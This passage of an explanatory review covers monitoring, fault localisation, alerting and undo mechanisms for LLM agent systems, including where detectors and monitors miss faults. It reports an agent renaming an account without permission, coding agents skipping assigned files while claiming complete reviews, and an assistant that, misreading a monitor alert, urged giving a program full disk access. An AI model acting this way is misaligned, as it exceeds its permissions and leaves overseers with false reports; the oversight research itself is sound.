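A Who&When method, modified to look for the same critical step, scored 18.8% on the shop tasks, 64.3% on the cloud incidents and 32.6% on the mixed tasks. AgentRx clearly did better, but much of its advantage comes from the judge. Giving the judge the violations helped most on the shop tasks, where the gain was equivalent to about five runs out of 39. On the web and file tasks, it was less than two runs out of 44. The best result on the cloud incidents came from a version that gave the judge a checklist of failure types and no violations.

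AgentRx may still help when it misses the exact step. On the web and file tasks, one version reduced the average distance between the chosen step and the right one from 22.5 steps to 12.4. A supervisor could read a dozen steps in either direction, though in a run of 33 steps that may cover most of it. The cheaper version of AgentRx costs about 18 cents per run, compared with 5 cents for the judge alone.

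Real violations can also mislead the judge. In one run, the coordinating agent wrongly treated a document as downloaded and planned the rest of the work on that basis. Much later, a content filter blocked a request. AgentRx flagged the block, and the judge named it as the cause of the failure, although the failure had begun with the agent's mistake about the download.

AgentRx also missed one kind of failure entirely. In a third of the failed shop runs, the annotators decided that the agent had lacked information about what the customer wanted. In the experiments that broke results down by type, the judge never classified any of these failures correctly, with or without the violations. A supervisor could help most easily in these cases, by asking the customer.

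Barke and colleagues tested AgentRx on 170 runs, all of which had failed, and the judge was given that information. They do not report how many violations AgentRx finds in successful runs. Anyone using AgentRx to raise alerts would need that figure to estimate what share of its alerts would be correct.

### Injected and natural faults

These faults arose while agents were working and were not planted, so people had to judge where each one began, and the answer depends on the definition. Who&When marks the error whose correction would have avoided the failure, Barke and colleagues mark the point where the agent could no longer recover, and Wang and colleagues mark where the trouble started. In one run that Barke and colleagues describe, the agents switched from the web browser to a file reader and so recovered from the failure that Who&When had marked. A later mistake about a file ended the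 run. A method can therefore score badly because it uses a slightly different definition from the one behind the labels.

When researchers inject a fault, they know exactly where it entered and what changed. This makes detectors easier to score, but the scores depend heavily on how obvious the fault is. Wang and colleagues cite Obada Kraishan's *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), in which agents used sabotaged tools. The agents flagged the fault in 91% of trials when a tool returned an explicit error, but in 59% when it returned a plausible wrong value.

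Natural faults tend to resemble the second kind: they are mostly decisions and false beliefs, which produce no error message and often affect many later steps before anyone sees a symptom. In LongRCA Bench, another collection that Wang and colleagues cite, the root cause lies a median of 48 steps before the end of the run, and the best method identified the exact step in 13.2% of cases. Catching injected tool errors is therefore an easier test for a monitor than catching natural faults. The percentages for injected and natural faults are not directly comparable, because Kraishan measured whether agents noticed a fault, while LongRCA measures whether a method can find its origin.

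### Detectors and what they miss

Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, trained conventional statistical models to flag runs that a supervisor should check for a faulty step. They recorded thousands of runs of two assistants, one that answers questions about the stock market and one that researches and writes documents. They described each run by 16 features, such as the number of tool calls, the time taken and the amount of text the language model processed.

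On the stock market assistant, a model trained on both normal and anomalous runs was right 98% of the time, compared with 96% for a model trained only on normal runs, which are easier to collect. On the writing assistant, the figures were 95% and 90%.

These results depend on what counts as an anomaly. Pathak and colleagues labelled a run anomalous if it departed from the path that an expert expected, called any agent or tool more than once, or contained a recorded error. By the second rule, a run is anomalous even if the agent sensibly repeats a search after a timeout. The number of tool calls was also among the most influential features, so the models partly relearned the labelling rule. A program that counted repeated calls could detect some of the same anomalies. Failures that the harness has already recorded as errors are also not silent.

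The labels also don't cover the content of the answer, so a run that follows the expected path but ends with a false statement counts as normal. On the night of the invented platform crisis, the assistant extracted points, combined them and sent a digest, much as on any other night. A detector of this kind could easily have passed that run.

Of 438 anomalous stock market runs in the test, the first model missed 13, and the second missed those 13 and three more, so running both would have caught no more anomalies than running the first alone. The missed runs tended to be short ones in which the agent took a wrong step without looping or triggering an error.

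More than half of the recorded runs were anomalous, which makes the alerts look more reliable than they would be in service. The published figures imply that the model trained on normal runs raised about 9 false alarms in 271 normal runs, or 3.3%. If only one run in 100 were anomalous, the formula for the share of true alarms gives

0.01 × 0.96 / (0.01 × 0.96 + 0.99 × 0.033) ≈ 0.23.

Fewer than one alert in four would then be true.

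Other monitors look at how a system processes its data. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) tested eight such monitors on an unfinished agent system for auditing company accounts. The researchers generated 120 sets of invoices, bank statements and similar documents, and planted one error in each of 100 sets. Some totals and unit prices were wrong, some quantities or supplier details did not match between documents, and some dates were out of order.

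The audit system had two integration defects, which the researchers knew about. It read every document as an invoice, and the part meant to compare documents never received the other documents. It therefore reported no problem in any set. The monitors' findings consistently showed that the system was misreading its documents, with about 46 findings per run from one monitor. But for all five kinds of planted error, the monitors' output was the same as for clean data.

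Boston and colleagues conclude that integration defects can hide errors in individual tasks, so a team should repair the defects first. That is sensible, but the experiment also shows how hard it is to choose which findings a person should see. The monitors produced 10,453 findings, and a fixed rule sent 243 of them to people. Of those, 220 came from hidden files that the test software had mistakenly counted as documents. The more than 10,000 findings about misread documents went to automatic tracking because the rule classed each one as minor, although together they revealed a defect that made the whole system useless. One alert saying that the same check had failed in every run would have been much more helpful than either list.

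Four of the five researchers work for Reins AI, so they have an interest in the method, but they openly report the missed errors and the hidden files.

### Undoing what an agent has done

A supervisor can restore an earlier copy of the agent's records, but this changes nothing outside the agent. Restoring the records of the agent that was looking for Alex Turner would not have changed the account's name back.

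| What the agent did | How to put it right |
|---|---|
| Wrote a false belief into its own notes | Restore the notes and remove the belief |
| Changed files in an isolated copy of a system | Discard the copy |
| Renamed an account or edited a shared record | Change it back, and find out who has used the wrong version |
| Made a payment or placed an order | Request a refund or cancellation, which may fail |
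| Sent a message or disclosed private data | Send a correction; the recipient has already received it |
| Deleted the only copy of some data | Nothing |

Even a simple retry can do damage. If an agent pays a bill and the network loses the confirmation, the agent cannot tell whether the payment went through, and if it tries again, it may pay the supplier twice. Wang and colleagues cite *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), in which a plain retry after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53% of trials.

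Ordinary programs attach a unique key to each request so that the service can recognise a repeat. This works less well if the key depends on the wording of the request, because a language model may phrase the second request differently. The harness should create the key when the agent first decides to act and reuse it for every retry. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), Jiapeng Li found that putting a key on every such request reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. If the service does not accept keys, the agent should check whether the first payment went through before trying again.

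Restoring a saved copy creates the same danger. If the copy predates the payment, the restored agent has no record of it and may pay again. *Safe to Resume?* (2026), by Guanlong Wu and colleagues, demonstrated such double payments. A log of external actions therefore has to survive the restoration, just as a recovery block's error log has to survive its rollback.

The safest approach is to delay irreversible actions. The harness can hold outgoing messages, payments and deletions in a queue until a check or a person approves them, while the agent continues with other work. Most agents can wait, unlike a rocket in flight. But if the queue holds too much, the supervisor will get many requests and may start approving them without reading them, much as the operator of the Therac-25 learned to press "P" to proceed.

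There is little evidence on how often agents do lasting damage in ordinary use. In 92 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues examined, no action affected a shared or outside system, because the tests took place in isolated environments.

### An alert for an agent's supervisor

An agent's supervisor needs much of the same information as the supervisor of the leaking tank, plus a record of what the agent has already changed. For the agent that was waiting for Alex Turner, an alert might look like this:

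| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Contradiction | The agent is waiting for Alex Turner, but the chat log shows that its question went to someone else |
| Where it may have begun | The agent renamed its own account instead of searching for Alex; or it later chose the wrong recipient |
| Task and limits | Ask Alex where the code is, copy it and start a server; no permission to change accounts |
| Changes outside the agent | One account renamed (reversible); one message sent (not reversible) |
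| Status | Paused; no other outgoing actions in the queue |
| Available actions | Restore the account's name, send the colleague a correction, and restart from before the renaming with an instruction to search for Alex |

The software should take the contradiction directly from the logs, because an agent's own account of its work can be false. Wang and colleagues cite *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), in which coding agents in 68% of runs skipped files they had been asked to review. In 80% of those runs, the agents claimed a complete review or did not mention the skipped files.

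The alert lists more than one possible origin because the methods for finding the faulty step are often wrong. It should link to each of these steps in the trajectory so that the supervisor can read the surrounding text. A label such as "verification failed" would not be enough, because different faults can lead an agent to approve a wrong result, and each needs a different repair. Wang and colleagues found 44 runs with a wrongly approved result, and the faults behind them included invented facts, misread data and a garbled description of the task.

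The actions suggested to the supervisor should also be specific. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Samaradivakara and colleagues, 2026), also cited by Wang and colleagues, 36 people supervised a coding agent. They felt confident while missing silent defects, because their general checks did not test for them. A supervisor is more likely to catch an error when told to "compare the recipient's name with the task" than when told to "review the agent's work".

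How long the supervisor has to respond usually depends on when the agent will take its next irreversible action. If the harness pauses the agent or holds that action, the supervisor gains time that the driver in Tempe did not have. A pause can still do harm, for instance if the agent has to renew a service before it expires, so the alert should state any deadline that still applies during the pause.

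The alert also has to stay out of the agent's own record. Wu describes an incident in which a monitor sent the owner an alert, and the assistant saved it in the chat history as an ordinary message. Thirty-six minutes later, the owner asked an unrelated question about the system's architecture. The language model treated the alert as part of the conversation it was continuing. It replied that it had received the alert's follow-up task, and told the owner to give a scheduling program full access to the computer's disk. Wu's system now labels alerts when it creates them and removes them before the language model reads the conversation.
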